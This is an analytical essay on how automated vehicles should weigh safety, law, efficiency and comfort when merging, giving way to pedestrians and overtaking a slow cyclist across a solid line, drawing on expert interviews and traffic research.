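Efficiency shows why most of the reasons have entries on more than one layer. A vehicle can save time strategically, by choosing a faster route, or tactically, by overtaking and not hesitating in traffic. In both cases, the reason is that people want to arrive without needless delay. Suryana and colleagues add that efficiency may even appear at the operational level. They give no example, but pulling away promptly when the light turns green would be one.

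Nevertheless, the operational cell for efficiency in the team's table reads "Not mentioned", as do 22 of the other 51 cells. The team explains that this means only that no expert raised the point, since in theory any reason could apply at any level. Designers should therefore not take the entry as permission to ignore people's time when programming the accelerator.

Some cells may be empty because of how the team sorted the reasons, even though an expert raised something relevant. For example, the team lists the advice to avoid harsh braking as tactical, but elsewhere it describes operational reasons as concerning real-time control actions, such as braking. Under that description, comfort would also have an operational entry.

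## Merging, giving way and driving near pedestrians

The Delft interviews contain only a few remarks on merging and giving way. Across the journal article and its preprint, Suryana and colleagues report comments on merging from five of the 18 experts, mostly a sentence or two long. The experts saw no video of a merge or a pedestrian crossing and did not rank anyone's interests in either, whereas they did for the slow cyclist. Their remarks therefore show what they wanted a vehicle to consider in these manoeuvres, but little about how they would weigh those considerations. Research on lorry drivers and a philosophical paper on mixed traffic fill some of the gaps.

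### Merging into traffic that has to make room

A car on a slip road has to join a lane of moving traffic before its own lane runs out. The planner needs the speeds and positions of the vehicles in that lane, the gaps between them and the length of road left. It also has to estimate whether the driver behind a gap will keep it open, which no sensor measures directly.

The researcher in human-AI interaction wanted the vehicle to position itself so that a crash is unlikely. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues add that staying behind another vehicle may carry little risk at first, but that long hesitation can become dangerous as the traffic changes. Two experts described merging as cooperation. A US human factors researcher wanted the vehicle to merge as other drivers expect, and the British researcher who models human behaviour wanted it to influence them through cooperative or predictable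 movements. The British researcher also asked for politeness, so probably did not mean that the car should edge over the line until somebody brakes. The British safety consultant wanted smooth merging, because sudden movements can startle or confuse people nearby.

Merging as others expect is difficult because drivers do not all expect the same thing. Dreger, de Winter and Happee (2019), in *How do drivers merge heavy goods vehicles onto freeways?*, cite a simulator study in which a vehicle on the motorway was 40 metres behind the merging driver and closing at 30 km/h, so it would catch up in just under five seconds. Drivers were about equally likely to merge ahead of it or behind it.

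Dreger and his co-authors interviewed 15 Dutch and German lorry drivers, who had driven lorries for 23.5 years on average. All 15 knew that the merging vehicle has to give way, but they also said it was important that motorway traffic make room for them. Eleven expected this courtesy. Other drivers show it by slowing down, moving one lane to the left or flashing their headlights, a signal that one of the lorry drivers admitted is against the rules. Another, when asked whether merging would become very difficult if nobody did this, answered, "Definitely, depending on traffic density".

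The lorry drivers found merging hardest in dense traffic that was still moving. Merging into a queue was no harder than merging into free-flowing traffic, because low speeds gave them time to judge the situation and another driver usually let them in. When communication failed, some drove past the end of the merging lane, particularly with a full load.

A planner that assumes nobody will make room may wait for a gap that dense traffic never offers, while one that assumes everybody will make room will eventually pull out in front of someone who does not. It would do better to signal, match the speed of the traffic, check whether the gap is opening and keep a second gap in reserve. Dreger and colleagues similarly recommend that support systems offer drivers an alternative when others are not willing to make room. Explicit negotiation between vehicles may be too slow. In one simulator study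 they cite, drivers who told each other their intentions needed 30 seconds for every lane change to succeed.

These interviews are good evidence that merging drivers rely on courtesy, but weaker evidence of how often they receive it. The lorry drivers blamed most conflicts on car drivers and praised other lorry drivers, and the study did not include car drivers' accounts. A European articulated lorry is about three times as long as a car and needs a larger gap, so car drivers probably depend less on others to make room, though the difference should shrink as traffic gets denser.

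### Who should adapt to whom

Human drivers can rely on courtesy because they roughly understand one another. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) discuss three ways to achieve something similar between people and automated vehicles. They take all three from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and find that each has significant drawbacks.

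One option is for automated vehicles to imitate human drivers, which could make them easier to understand at a merge. But they would copy common offences such as speeding, and unelected programmers would in effect be deciding which traffic laws count. The second option is for people to adapt to the vehicles, for example through speed limiters in ordinary cars or wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is at risk. This makes traffic more predictable but reduces freedom and privacy. It is also unfair to pedestrians, who had no say in whether automated vehicles came onto their roads. The third option is to hand difficult situations back to a human driver. This makes it clearer who is accountable, but the handover is itself a risk, and a driver who needs 20 seconds to take over would be too late on a slip road.

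Mecacci and colleagues propose asking instead whose reasons the vehicle should follow at each moment. They work through the example of a zebra crossing, where pedestrians need the vehicle to give way.

### Giving way to people on foot

Near a crossing, the vehicle has to find out who is there, whether they mean to cross and whether they have understood what it is about to do. The motion planning researcher in the Delft study wanted it to predict pedestrians' movements at both marked and unmarked crossings, to prevent unsafe encounters. Unmarked places are harder because no markings suggest where somebody will step out. Mecacci and his co-authors point out that people regularly cross away from zebra crossings, and that they in turn judge from an approaching vehicle's behaviour whether it will slow down.

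Suryana and colleagues report that, for this reason, the vehicle should slow down clearly so that pedestrians can judge whether to go. (They credit this advice to the British researcher on user experience in their text, but credit a similar point to the British human factors researcher in their table.) The advice does not mention timing. Slowing early leaves more time to correct a misunderstanding, but it only helps if the pedestrian notices that the vehicle is slowing.

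According to the preprint, slowing down can also invite a pedestrian to cross. Giving this signal by accident is risky, because a car also slows down to park or when something has gone wrong, and a pedestrian may not see the difference. The British safety consultant wanted vehicles to distinguish actions that respond to the traffic from actions that serve the trip. A planner that did so could avoid slowing for a parking space where a pedestrian would take it as an invitation to cross.

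### When giving way is needless

The user experience researcher also said that the vehicle should not yield when this would disrupt its occupants unnecessarily. According to the preprint, needless yielding can confuse or unsettle passengers, and the vehicle should avoid it while remaining attentive to other road users. The driving strategy consultant also objected to excessive yielding, but for the sake of the drivers behind.

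This advice conflicts with protecting pedestrians, because a vehicle often cannot tell in advance whether yielding is needless. Suppose one in 50 people who stand at the kerb watching the traffic steps out in front of the car. A car that slows for all of them will slow unnecessarily 49 times out of 50, which its passengers will understandably find tiresome. But if nothing distinguished the one person from the other 49 beforehand, the car had the same reason to slow each time. It would not have that reason to slow for a man sitting on a bench with his back to the road. The advice is safe if "needless" means that the evidence at the time shows nobody is about to cross, but it becomes dangerous if a planner learns from its record that most yielding turns out to be unnecessary.

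Better prediction would reduce the conflict but not remove it. When a prediction is still uncertain, the occupants could lose a few seconds and some comfort, while the pedestrian could be injured. In the published remarks, the researcher does not say how certain the vehicle should be before it drives on, so the remarks are not evidence that the researcher would accept more danger to pedestrians for a smoother ride.

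The zebra crossing proposal ranks pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, followed by the people in vehicles, the vehicle's designers and the road authority. The vehicle follows the first group in this order whose aims are compatible with those of all the groups after it. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully therefore takes precedence over a passenger in a hurry, and the car stops even if the passenger tries to override it. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that putting pedestrians ahead of vehicle users is a normative decision and does not follow from how close each group's reasons are to the vehicle's behaviour.

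They make an exception for pedestrians who exploit the vehicle's caution, for instance by deliberately holding up traffic. The user then decides how the vehicle responds, and may honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian or leave the response to the software. The vehicle must still not hit the pedestrian, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies.

The exception depends on recognising bad intentions. Someone who lingers on a crossing may be blocking the car for fun, or may be frail, lost or waiting for a child. The paper does not say how a vehicle could tell when a person is disregarding everybody else's reasons, although it suggests that clever road design could help. Honking at a frail person is worse than losing half a minute to a prankster, so a vehicle should need strong evidence before it applies the exception.

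### What the situation changes

The experts also described circumstances in which ordinary driving would not be good enough. They gave safety as the reason in all five cases below.

| Situation | What the vehicle has to find out | What the expert wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | Where a person could be hidden | Act in advance and leave extra room |
| Unreliable sensors | What it can still detect | Assess the whole situation before responding |
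| Pedestrian zone | Where people are walking | Limit speed and leave space to pass |
| Traffic faster than the limit | How fast others are really driving | Adapt to realistic traffic speeds |
| Driver running a red light | Whether cross traffic is stopping | Brake to avoid a collision |

The advice on blocked views came from a US researcher on technical validation and travel behaviour. A simple calculation shows how much difference it can make to speed. At a speed of *v* metres per second, a car that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a distance of

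*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². If a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 18 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. If the pedestrian could appear 6 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. Moving sideways, away from the van, helps as well, because the car's sensors can see further behind it and the pedestrian has more room.

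According to the preprint, the same researcher wanted the vehicle to prepare for people who might enter a junction even where the law gives no reason to expect them. The consultant on driving strategy applied similar reasoning to drivers who run red lights. A green light means only that cross traffic should stop, so the vehicle still has to check whether it does.

The software quality engineer's advice on failing sensors is harder to follow during a merge, because the lane may end before a full assessment is complete. Suryana and colleagues list this among the situations to plan for, which seems right, since designers can work out in advance when the vehicle should abandon a merge and when finishing it is safer. The engineer also wanted clear hazard warnings so that other people do not misread the vehicle when something abnormal happens.

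The US safety consultant's advice on speed is more contentious. In the preprint, the consultant accepts exceeding the limit when keeping to it would increase the risk. For example, if traffic is moving at 110 km/h where the limit is 100, a car that joins at 100 forces the drivers behind it to brake or change lanes. Mecacci and colleagues describe three conditions under which human drivers may break a traffic rule: no lawful way to avoid a substantial risk is reasonably available, the violation is no more serious than the risk requires, and the driver can be held accountable for it. The first condition supports this advice more strongly during the few seconds of a merge than on the open motorway, where the car can usually keep right at a legal speed.

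### Dutch cyclists, Californian crossings

Whether yielding is needless also depends on where the vehicle is. The social scientist in the Netherlands compared how Dutch and American cyclists behave towards pedestrians. Dutch cyclists usually ride on unless a pedestrian is clearly committed to stepping into the road. If they followed only the rule "do not harm", they would stop for every pedestrian who might get in their way. In California, people could regard riding on as improper or even immoral. The preprint adds that cyclists in both countries want to avoid harm, so the difference lies in local norms rather than moral disagreement. The social scientist concluded that automated vehicles should adjust to local expectations about yielding.

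In a separate interview, the US safety consultant in effect replied that an automated vehicle should obey traffic law even where local drivers do not, for example at roundabouts. In the consultant's view, it should recognise unsafe habits so that it can navigate traffic reliably, but should not copy them, however common they are.

The two positions are largely compatible, because a vehicle can use local custom to predict what other people will do without adopting it. At a roundabout where drivers often push in, it can leave room for them and still give way itself. The positions conflict when the custom concerns the vehicle's own behaviour and people disagree about whether it is safe. Dutch cyclists' habit may work well for bicycles, which are light and narrow enough to swerve around a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly. A car is heavier and has less room to swerve, so a planner should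 not copy the habit just because local pedestrians are used to it from cyclists.

The consultant's two remarks also seem to conflict, since driving above the limit to keep up with traffic is both common and illegal. The consultant was most likely judging habits by whether they make traffic safer. By that test, matching the flow may be acceptable, but ignoring the rules at a roundabout is not. A designer using this test would need crash data for each habit and each place, not just knowledge of what local drivers usually do.

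## Overtaking a slow cyclist across a solid line

The experts said much more about overtaking than about merging or giving way, because the interviewer showed them an overtaking case. They saw a short video with a written description, which Suryana and colleagues quote in the preprint. A passenger is on the way to the office in an automated vehicle and has an important meeting. At the current speed, the passenger will arrive on time in 20 minutes. Solid double yellow lines, which traffic in both directions must not cross, run down the middle of the road. The vehicle comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. No safe passing zone is visible, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

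Experts had a reason to keep the vehicle in its lane if they focused most on the missing passing zone, and a reason to let it overtake if they focused most on the empty lane. The description also omits the vehicle's speed, the country, the level of automation and any traffic behind. The experts had to make assumptions about these details, and their answers often depend on what they assumed.

### What waiting costs

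A vehicle that would otherwise travel at speed *v* but follows a cyclist at half that speed for a distance *d* loses

*d*/(*v*/2) − *d*/*v* = *d*/*v*

in time. At 30 km/h, each kilometre behind the cyclist takes four minutes instead of two. If the solid line ends after 300 metres, the passenger loses 36 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. If the line and the cyclist both continue for the remaining 10 kilometres, the passenger arrives 20 minutes late. At 50 km/h, with the cyclist at 25, each kilometre costs only 1.2 minutes.

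The case for overtaking on the passenger's behalf therefore depends heavily on how long the solid line is, which the experts did not know. A vehicle with a detailed map could look up the length and compare the delay with the risk of crossing the line. It could also tell the passenger how long the wait will be, which might make an impatient person less likely to take the wheel.

### What experts expected and what they preferred

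The experts first had to predict and explain what all the traffic participants would do next. Some also said what the vehicle should do, although these questions didn't ask for that. Suryana and colleagues therefore distinguish the expected action, which an expert predicts, from the preferred action, which an expert recommends. The table counts the experts named in the article's text for each answer. The text names some experts only as examples, so the true numbers may be higher.

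| Answer | Experts named | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle will follow | 5 | Traffic rules, avoiding a collision |
| The vehicle should follow | 1 | Traffic rules |
| The vehicle will overtake | 6 | Saving time, a driver who takes over, traffic rules |
| The vehicle should overtake | 6 | Traffic flow, safety, comfort, the cyclist's stress, emissions, acceptance |

Experts who expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist mostly gave one of two reasons. The legal researcher and the US researcher on technical validation said manufacturers program these vehicles to obey traffic law. The US researcher on safety validation and the British human factors researcher said the vehicle would stay behind to avoid a collision. The researcher on technical validation also thought the wait might frustrate the person in the vehicle, but did not treat this as a reason against following.

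Only the legal researcher, the study's sole legal specialist, said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. This expert argued that automated vehicles are currently programmed to follow the rules and that this should not change. The expert's legal background may explain this view, but one person cannot show what lawyers think. Other experts may also have preferred staying behind. The interviewer asked for preferences only later, when the experts ranked three manoeuvres, including staying behind the cyclist, and the article does not report those rankings.

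The six experts who said the vehicle should overtake were mainly worried about disrupted traffic. The researcher in human-AI interaction and the US safety consultant thought holding up traffic could increase risk, and the consultant added that it would raise emissions. Three experts said a cyclist may feel uncomfortable or stressed when a vehicle follows closely without passing. The British human factors researcher expected overly cautious vehicles to frustrate people and lose public acceptance. Three of the six acknowledged that overtaking might break a traffic rule, but the group generally did not think strict compliance should outweigh safety and traffic flow.

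The British human factors researcher expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist but preferred it to overtake. These answers are compatible, since a person can predict behaviour they don't want. But the article's discussion also describes this expert as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle, which does not fit the preference for overtaking. This may be a mistake, since the description would suit the legal researcher, whose number in the study is one higher.

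Suryana and colleagues observe that personal motives, such as arriving on time, often shaped the actions experts expected, while collective values, such as sustainability and shared road safety, influenced the actions they preferred. They interpret this as a tension between personal and collective interests, but the difference between predicting and recommending could produce the same pattern. Someone predicting what a commuter will do thinks about commuters' motives, such as the fear of being late, whereas someone recommending what a vehicle should do has to give reasons that other people can accept. The predictions are therefore mostly evidence about motives. The few volunteered preferences are a better source of the justifying reasons that the theory of meaningful human control requires.

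### Who does the overtaking

Five of the six experts listed as predicting an overtake described a human driver taking over to do it. The US software quality engineer said this most explicitly, predicting that the vehicle would stay behind because its software follows the rules strictly, and that the driver would override it to get to work on time. The British researcher who models human behaviour also expected the vehicle to follow at first and the driver to step in if the delay grew. The traffic psychologist thought drivers would find it uncomfortable to drive so slowly on a road built for higher speeds. The AI ethicist said a vehicle that stayed behind with the opposite lane empty would seem "stupid" to human drivers. The researcher in Israel expected a temporary takeover, and only if it put nobody at risk.

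A driver has to take over only if the software does not overtake by itself, so these five answers are closer to a prediction that the vehicle will follow the cyclist and that its driver will lose patience. Almost all the experts therefore expected the software to stay behind, and only the British safety consultant expected it to overtake.

Saving time was among the most frequent reasons for an expected overtake, but it was mostly the driver's reason for overruling the vehicle. It does not show that experts thought a planner would or should cross a solid line to save its passenger time. The entry for rule compliance is even more misleading, because it lists two conflicting answers as reasons for overtaking. The consultant cited the traffic rules because they allowed the overtake, whereas the software quality engineer cited them as the reason the vehicle would not overtake and the driver would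 have to do it.

The five experts also assumed that someone in the vehicle could drive it. The description mentions only a passenger, who could only wait if the vehicle had no steering wheel. According to Suryana and colleagues, experts who assumed that no manual override was available gave other reasons, including environmental impact, interaction management and acceptance. This makes sense because, without a driver to make the exception, an expert has to decide whether the software should make it, and needs reasons that would justify a manufacturer's choice.

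A takeover leaves the most dangerous part of the manoeuvre to a person who is annoyed, in a hurry and perhaps not fully attentive a moment earlier, even though the software obeys the law and the human accepts responsibility for breaking it. The vehicle has also not tracked the passenger's wish to arrive on time, since that wish was satisfied only by switching the automation off. The researcher on road users and infrastructure, who wanted the vehicle to overtake, said that they would take control and pass the cyclist themselves. If many people would do the same, cars will still overtake despite a rule that prevents the software from doing so.

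### How safety supports both choices

The experts who mentioned safety had different dangers in mind. The motion planning researcher considered overtaking risky and therefore thought safety favoured following the cyclist. The US safety consultant thought safety favoured overtaking, because a slow vehicle disrupts the traffic around it. The driving strategy consultant also linked safety to steady traffic flow. The researcher on road users and infrastructure was concerned about the workload of a driver who has to follow a bicycle for a long time, and the social scientist was concerned about leaving the cyclist enough room.

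A rough calculation shows how much clear road the car needs. Suppose it passes at a steady 30 km/h while the cyclist rides at 15 km/h, and it moves out 8 metres behind the bicycle and returns 8 metres ahead of it. If the car is 4.5 metres long and the bicycle is 2 metres long, the car has to gain 22.5 metres on the cyclist, which takes 5.4 seconds. In that time the car travels 45 metres and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 75 metres, so the manoeuvre needs at least 120 metres of visibly clear road, plus a margin. A car that has already slowed to the cyclist's speed needs more because it must first accelerate.

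An empty opposite lane is therefore not enough. The lane will probably stay empty for long enough if the vehicle can see 300 metres ahead, but the planner cannot determine this if a bend hides the road after 80 metres. People also appear to respond to this difference. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a driving simulator study in which 30 people decided whether to overtake a slow car. They were more likely to overtake when the oncoming vehicle was farther away and when it would take longer to arrive.

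According to the description, the solid line is there for safety reasons, so a planner should treat it as a warning that the road may be more dangerous than it looks, for instance because of a dip or a hidden entrance. But passing a bicycle takes much less road than passing a car moving at normal speed, so a stretch that is too short for passing a car may be long enough for passing a bicycle.

The danger from disrupted traffic depends on the traffic behind the automated vehicle. The description mentions no following traffic, but the British safety consultant wanted to avoid frustrating following drivers and the driving strategy consultant cited traffic flow. If ten cars are waiting, one of their drivers may attempt a dangerous overtake past both the automated vehicle and the bicycle, which would be a safety reason not to stay behind the cyclist. If the road behind is empty, the arguments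 from traffic flow largely disappear, leaving the interests of the passenger and the cyclist. A vehicle can check for following traffic with its rear sensors, so a planner need not give these arguments the same weight on every road.

The vehicle can also affect the strength of another reason, the cyclist's stress. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, describes tailgating as dangerous and intimidating and advises drivers to leave enough space to stop safely. At 15 km/h, a two-second gap is just over 8 metres, and a planner could easily leave twice that. The three experts who mentioned stress objected to the vehicle following too closely. Dropping back would address at least part of their objection without crossing the line, although it wouldn't get the passenger to the meeting any sooner.

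### What the law allows

The British safety consultant expected the vehicle to overtake because, in the United Kingdom, a driver may pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. This is close to the official rule. The Highway Code's *Using the road* forbids crossing or straddling double white lines to overtake when the nearer line is solid, but refers drivers to an exception in rule 129. That rule allows a driver to cross the line if necessary, provided the road is clear, to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. The marking has legal force under *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*.

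The exception covers the case in the video only if the vehicle was travelling at 32 km/h or less, since the cyclist travels at half the vehicle's speed. The vehicle's speed is not given.

| Vehicle's speed | Cyclist's speed | Time lost per kilometre of following | Does the British exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15 km/h | 2 minutes | Yes, if crossing is necessary and the road is clear |
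| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 1.2 minutes | No |

The exception applies to slow cyclists, who delay cars the most and whom a car can pass in the shortest distance. It is also fairly easy to program, because an automated vehicle can measure a bicycle's speed more accurately than most drivers can estimate it. But because the exception sets a sharp limit on the cyclist's speed, a cyclist who reaches the top of a hill and speeds up from 15 to 18 km/h as the car draws level could make a lawful overtake unlawful. Braking to fall back behind the bicycle might then be more dangerous than finishing. A cautious planner would start overtaking only when the cyclist is well below the limit and unlikely to speed up.

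On a British road at 30 km/h, a vehicle can keep strictly to the law and still pass the cyclist with a wide gap, so the legal researcher's principle no longer conflicts with the preference for overtaking. The apparent disagreement between the legal researcher and the six experts who favoured overtaking is therefore partly about what the country's law permits.

Experts from the same country did not always assume the same law. The British researcher who models human behaviour thought overtaking was forbidden and so expected a takeover, while the British consultant thought it was legal. The researcher's assumption matches the description, in which the lines prohibit crossing. The consultant appears to have applied the British rule instead. In the United States, road rules are largely set by each state, so the six American experts could also have had different rules in mind. Some of the answers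 therefore differ because the experts assumed different facts, which the interviewer could have settled by naming a country and a speed.

Where no exception applies, the vehicle would have to break the law to pass with a safe gap. If the lane is 3 metres wide and the cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb, a gap of 1.5 metres leaves half a metre for the car, so a car 1.8 metres wide would cross the line by 1.3 metres. Mecacci and his co-authors would permit a violation only if there is no reasonably available lawful way to avoid a substantial risk. The vehicle can usually avoid the risk lawfully by following at a comfortable distance, so their test favours waiting unless a queue or some other hazard makes that dangerous too. A passenger's need to get to a meeting would not justify crossing the line.

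### What cyclists and drivers already do

The interviewer asked about all traffic participants, but most of the experts considered only the vehicle's actions. The cyclist can also end the wait. For *Resilient interactions between cyclists and drivers*, Parnell, Merriman and Plant (2024) held two focus groups and five interviews in Britain with 14 people, half of whom both cycled and drove. They asked how an overtake usually goes and found informal rules that are not in official guidance.

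Cyclists said they mostly try to make passing easy and pull in if necessary. One described this as politeness towards a lorry driver who had waited patiently. Another signals left before pulling off the road so that a hesitant driver can begin to overtake. But cyclists who feel they need more space may move out into the road to stop a driver from passing too soon. A planner has to recognise these signals, although a cyclist who moves out may instead be avoiding a pothole, a drain or a puddle. The vehicle should hold back in either case, so the planner does not need to identify the reason.

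Drivers described pressure from the queue behind them, which supports the experts' concern about following traffic, though some would still wait on a hill or a bend. Drivers also judged how steadily a cyclist was riding and allowed more room in wind and rain. A planner could sensibly do both, because wobbling and gusts make the cyclist more likely to swerve. One driver felt more confident about overtaking people in proper cycling gear. Clothing is much weaker evidence of whether a cyclist will swerve, and a vehicle that left less room for people in cycling gear would treat them worse for how they dress.

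Other habits are less suitable for copying. Several drivers accelerate hard to get past quickly, and some were aware that the noise could affect the cyclist. Speed has a safety benefit, since passing at 40 km/h instead of 30 in the earlier example would cut the time from 5.4 to 3.2 seconds. But it also exposes the cyclist to a faster and probably louder car. Drivers disagreed about whether to indicate. Some thought it could confuse people, while others wanted to warn the drivers behind. Cyclists said they could not easily see the indicator.

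These accounts partly support the experts' claim about the cyclist's stress. Cyclists reported feeling pressure to let cars pass, and some said they often could not tell whether the driver had seen them. One cyclist seeks reassurance through eye contact with the driver, which an automated vehicle cannot offer. Parnell and colleagues also cite research in which cyclists were less confident of being detected by an automated vehicle than by a human driver. Being followed by a car with nobody visibly in charge may therefore be more stressful than being followed by an ordinary one.

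However, Parnell and colleagues found that people also find being overtaken dangerous and a cause of anxiety. An expert who counts the stress of being followed as a reason to overtake should also count the stress of being overtaken. The accounts are not enough to determine which is greater, because they come from a small group of volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the road in the researchers' example had a painted cycle lane. Neither this study nor the Delft interviews measured how cyclists react to a vehicle behind them. An experiment that varied the following distance and recorded cyclists' stress and steering would test whether dropping back is enough to put them at ease.

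Participants also considered 1.5 metres a good minimum gap for automated vehicles to leave, with more for people who need it. Several wanted to know when the vehicle was about to pass, perhaps through a sound, and some wanted a display on its front to show that it is slowing down. If cyclists could see that the vehicle had detected them and would wait, they would have less reason to pull into the gutter to let it by.

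## Which reasons prevail when they conflict

An expert who wants the vehicle to overtake the slow cyclist has to treat some reason as more important than staying behind the solid line, while one who wants it to wait has to treat some reason as more important than the delay to drivers behind. Suryana and colleagues inferred some of these priorities from the experts' open answers about the video, then asked the experts directly to rank three people's intentions.

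### Priorities inferred from the open answers

The team searched the experts' answers for statements that weighed one reason against another. If an expert accepted crossing the line to spare the cyclist discomfort, the team concluded that the expert put the cyclist's comfort above strict obedience to the rule. If an expert rejected the overtake despite the delay, the team concluded that the expert put the rule above the driver's time.

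Safety took priority over the other reasons. Even experts who expected or favoured an overtake set conditions, such as an empty opposite lane or enough distance from the cyclist. Experts often mentioned time, comfort and clear interaction, but mostly as benefits worth having once the manoeuvre was safe. The team calls obeying the law a "conditional obligation", which can be overridden when safety and traffic flow weigh against it.

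The finding about safety is well supported, but it does little to decide which manoeuvre is right, because experts who agreed on it still recommended opposite ones. The finding about the law is less well supported. The team cites four experts as saying that safety and traffic flow could justify crossing the line, but two of them are weak evidence for this. The British safety consultant thought the overtake was legal anyway, and the British researcher who models human behaviour was only predicting how drivers weigh the rules against being late. The three experts who recommended overtaking while acknowledging that it might break the law are better evidence.

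### Ranking the cyclist, the policymaker and the passenger

Seventeen experts ranked three intentions that the interviewer had set out. The passenger wants to reach the office on time, the cyclist wants a safe buffer, and the road policymaker put the double lines there for public safety.

| Person | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
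| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Experts who put the cyclist first cited the cyclist's lack of protection and a moral duty to minimise harm. The user experience researcher added Vision Zero, the policy goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road, and the traffic psychologist added the legal principle of protecting vulnerable road users. Nobody put the passenger first, because the car protects its occupants and being on time matters less than another person's safety. Some experts ranked the passenger second, because the passenger is directly involved in the situation.

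Suryana and colleagues identify only three of the five experts who put the policymaker first. The researcher in Israel and the British safety consultant saw policymakers as legitimate representatives of the public interest, who build safety into roads and rules. The legal researcher said policymakers' priorities should align with protecting vulnerable people, so putting policymakers first would also help the cyclist. Readers cannot work out the other two by elimination, because the team's lists of experts contradict each other about the British human factors researcher.

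Only three complete orders fit the totals. No expert put the cyclist last, so all five who put the policymaker first must have put the cyclist second. The other 12 put the cyclist first but split over who came second. The right-hand column below shows what a vehicle would do if it followed each order strictly and could overtake safely.

| Complete order | Experts | Resulting manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
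| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Overtake |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Wait |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Wait |

The manoeuvre depends on whom the experts rank second, after the cyclist, because the vehicle can give the cyclist a safe buffer either by staying well back or by passing wide. Suryana and colleagues summarise the ranking as vulnerable people first, the safety of the system second and individual convenience last. Ten of the 17 experts rank system safety above individual convenience, but the most common single order puts the passenger's meeting above the policymaker's lines.

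The experts probably did not mean their rankings so strictly. The researcher in human-AI interaction and the US safety consultant apparently ranked the policymaker above the passenger, yet both recommended overtaking. They were worried about disrupted traffic, and the ranking did not include the drivers behind. The ranking also does not separate how much each person matters from how much their wishes matter. The passenger wanted to be on time and the cyclist wanted to be safe, so the result is better evidence that safety outweighs punctuality than that cyclists outweigh passengers.

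The US researcher on technical validation refused to rank anyone, arguing that legal and safety obligations should determine what the vehicle does and that trading preferences against each other is inappropriate. This objection is reasonable, since listing a wish to be on time beside somebody's safety in a questionnaire does not mean the two should be weighed against each other. Following the cyclist at a comfortable distance also meets both obligations, at least on a quiet road. But the expert's position does not settle what the vehicle should do when the obligations conflict, for instance when it can avoid a child who runs into the road only by crossing a solid line.

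### A principle in three parts

From the two analyses, Suryana and colleagues derive a principle for the cyclist case:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better protected people, including the vehicle's occupants.
2. The vehicle obeys the law by default. Carefully constrained exceptions may be justified if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks, but only if the vehicle can keep everyone fully safe.
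3. An exception must serve the public good and not just the occupants' convenience.

Suppose the vehicle has 300 metres of empty lane in view and five cars waiting behind. Staying put delays several people and may make the cyclist uneasy, so the vehicle may cross the line. If nobody is behind and the cyclist is at ease with a car 20 metres back, only the occupant would gain from overtaking, so the vehicle has to wait. The principle doesn't settle the cases in between, because it sets no threshold for how many delayed drivers or how much unease are enough. The demand for full safety is also unclear. Read literally, it rules out every overtake, because a cyclist can always swerve. It could instead mean that overtaking must be no more dangerous to anyone than waiting, but that would require comparing two small probabilities of harm.

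The principle of putting the cyclist first is easiest to apply when a bend hides the road after 80 metres. The vehicle cannot see far enough to overtake safely, so it waits, however long the queue behind it. If impatient drivers in the queue start to overtake into the bend, waiting also endangers the cyclist, and the principle no longer settles whether to wait or overtake. The vehicle might do best to pull into a lay-by and let the queue past.

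If a passenger is late and the road is otherwise empty, the vehicle waits, because only the passenger would benefit from an exception. Here the principle contradicts the order that seven experts gave. It also doesn't settle cases of serious personal need, such as a passenger having a heart attack, for whom a faster trip is more than a convenience. And if there were a single car behind, a designer could claim to meet the condition by presenting the passenger's gain as a public one.

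### Is the law a baseline or a guide?

Suryana and colleagues say the experts disagreed about traffic rules. They list four as treating the rules as a strict moral baseline: the researcher in human-AI interaction, the researcher on safety validation, the British human factors researcher and the legal researcher. The US safety consultant treated the rules as a guide that safety or fairness could override. But two of the four recommended overtaking the cyclist, so the split is less clear than the list suggests. Those two may have been thinking of ordinary driving when they answered the general question, or may have always meant that the rules are a default with exceptions.

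D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose rules for situations in which the traffic code conflicts with the care a vehicle owes to people, and these rules make a good test of both views. They start from the necessity defence in US law, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. On their proposal, a vehicle may set aside an explicit traffic rule only under four conditions:

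- It has to do so to avoid or soften an imminent collision.
- No lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision.
- Obeying the rule would predictably cause greater harm.
- The exception does not breach the duty of care to any other road user.

The planner must also predict that the vehicle will be back within the law, or in a safe state, by the end of the planned path, which usually covers about ten seconds.

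In their own example, a pedestrian suddenly steps out on a road with a double yellow line, and the vehicle cannot stop in time. If the opposite lane is empty, the vehicle may cross the line. Treating the rules as an absolute baseline would require it to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian, so anyone who holds that the rules are fixed needs at least an exception for emergencies.

The view of rules as a guide is hard to defend in the cyclist case. The vehicle can slow down to avoid a collision, so D'Amato and his co-authors would have it wait. They would not accept traffic flow, emissions or the cyclist's unease as grounds for crossing the line. They argue that if vehicles obey the code, lawmakers can change how they drive by changing the code, which gives lawmakers more influence than they have over human drivers. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators,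 where the public can have a say, rather than decide privately which laws to follow. This fits meaningful human control well, because lawmakers' reasons are among those a vehicle has to track.

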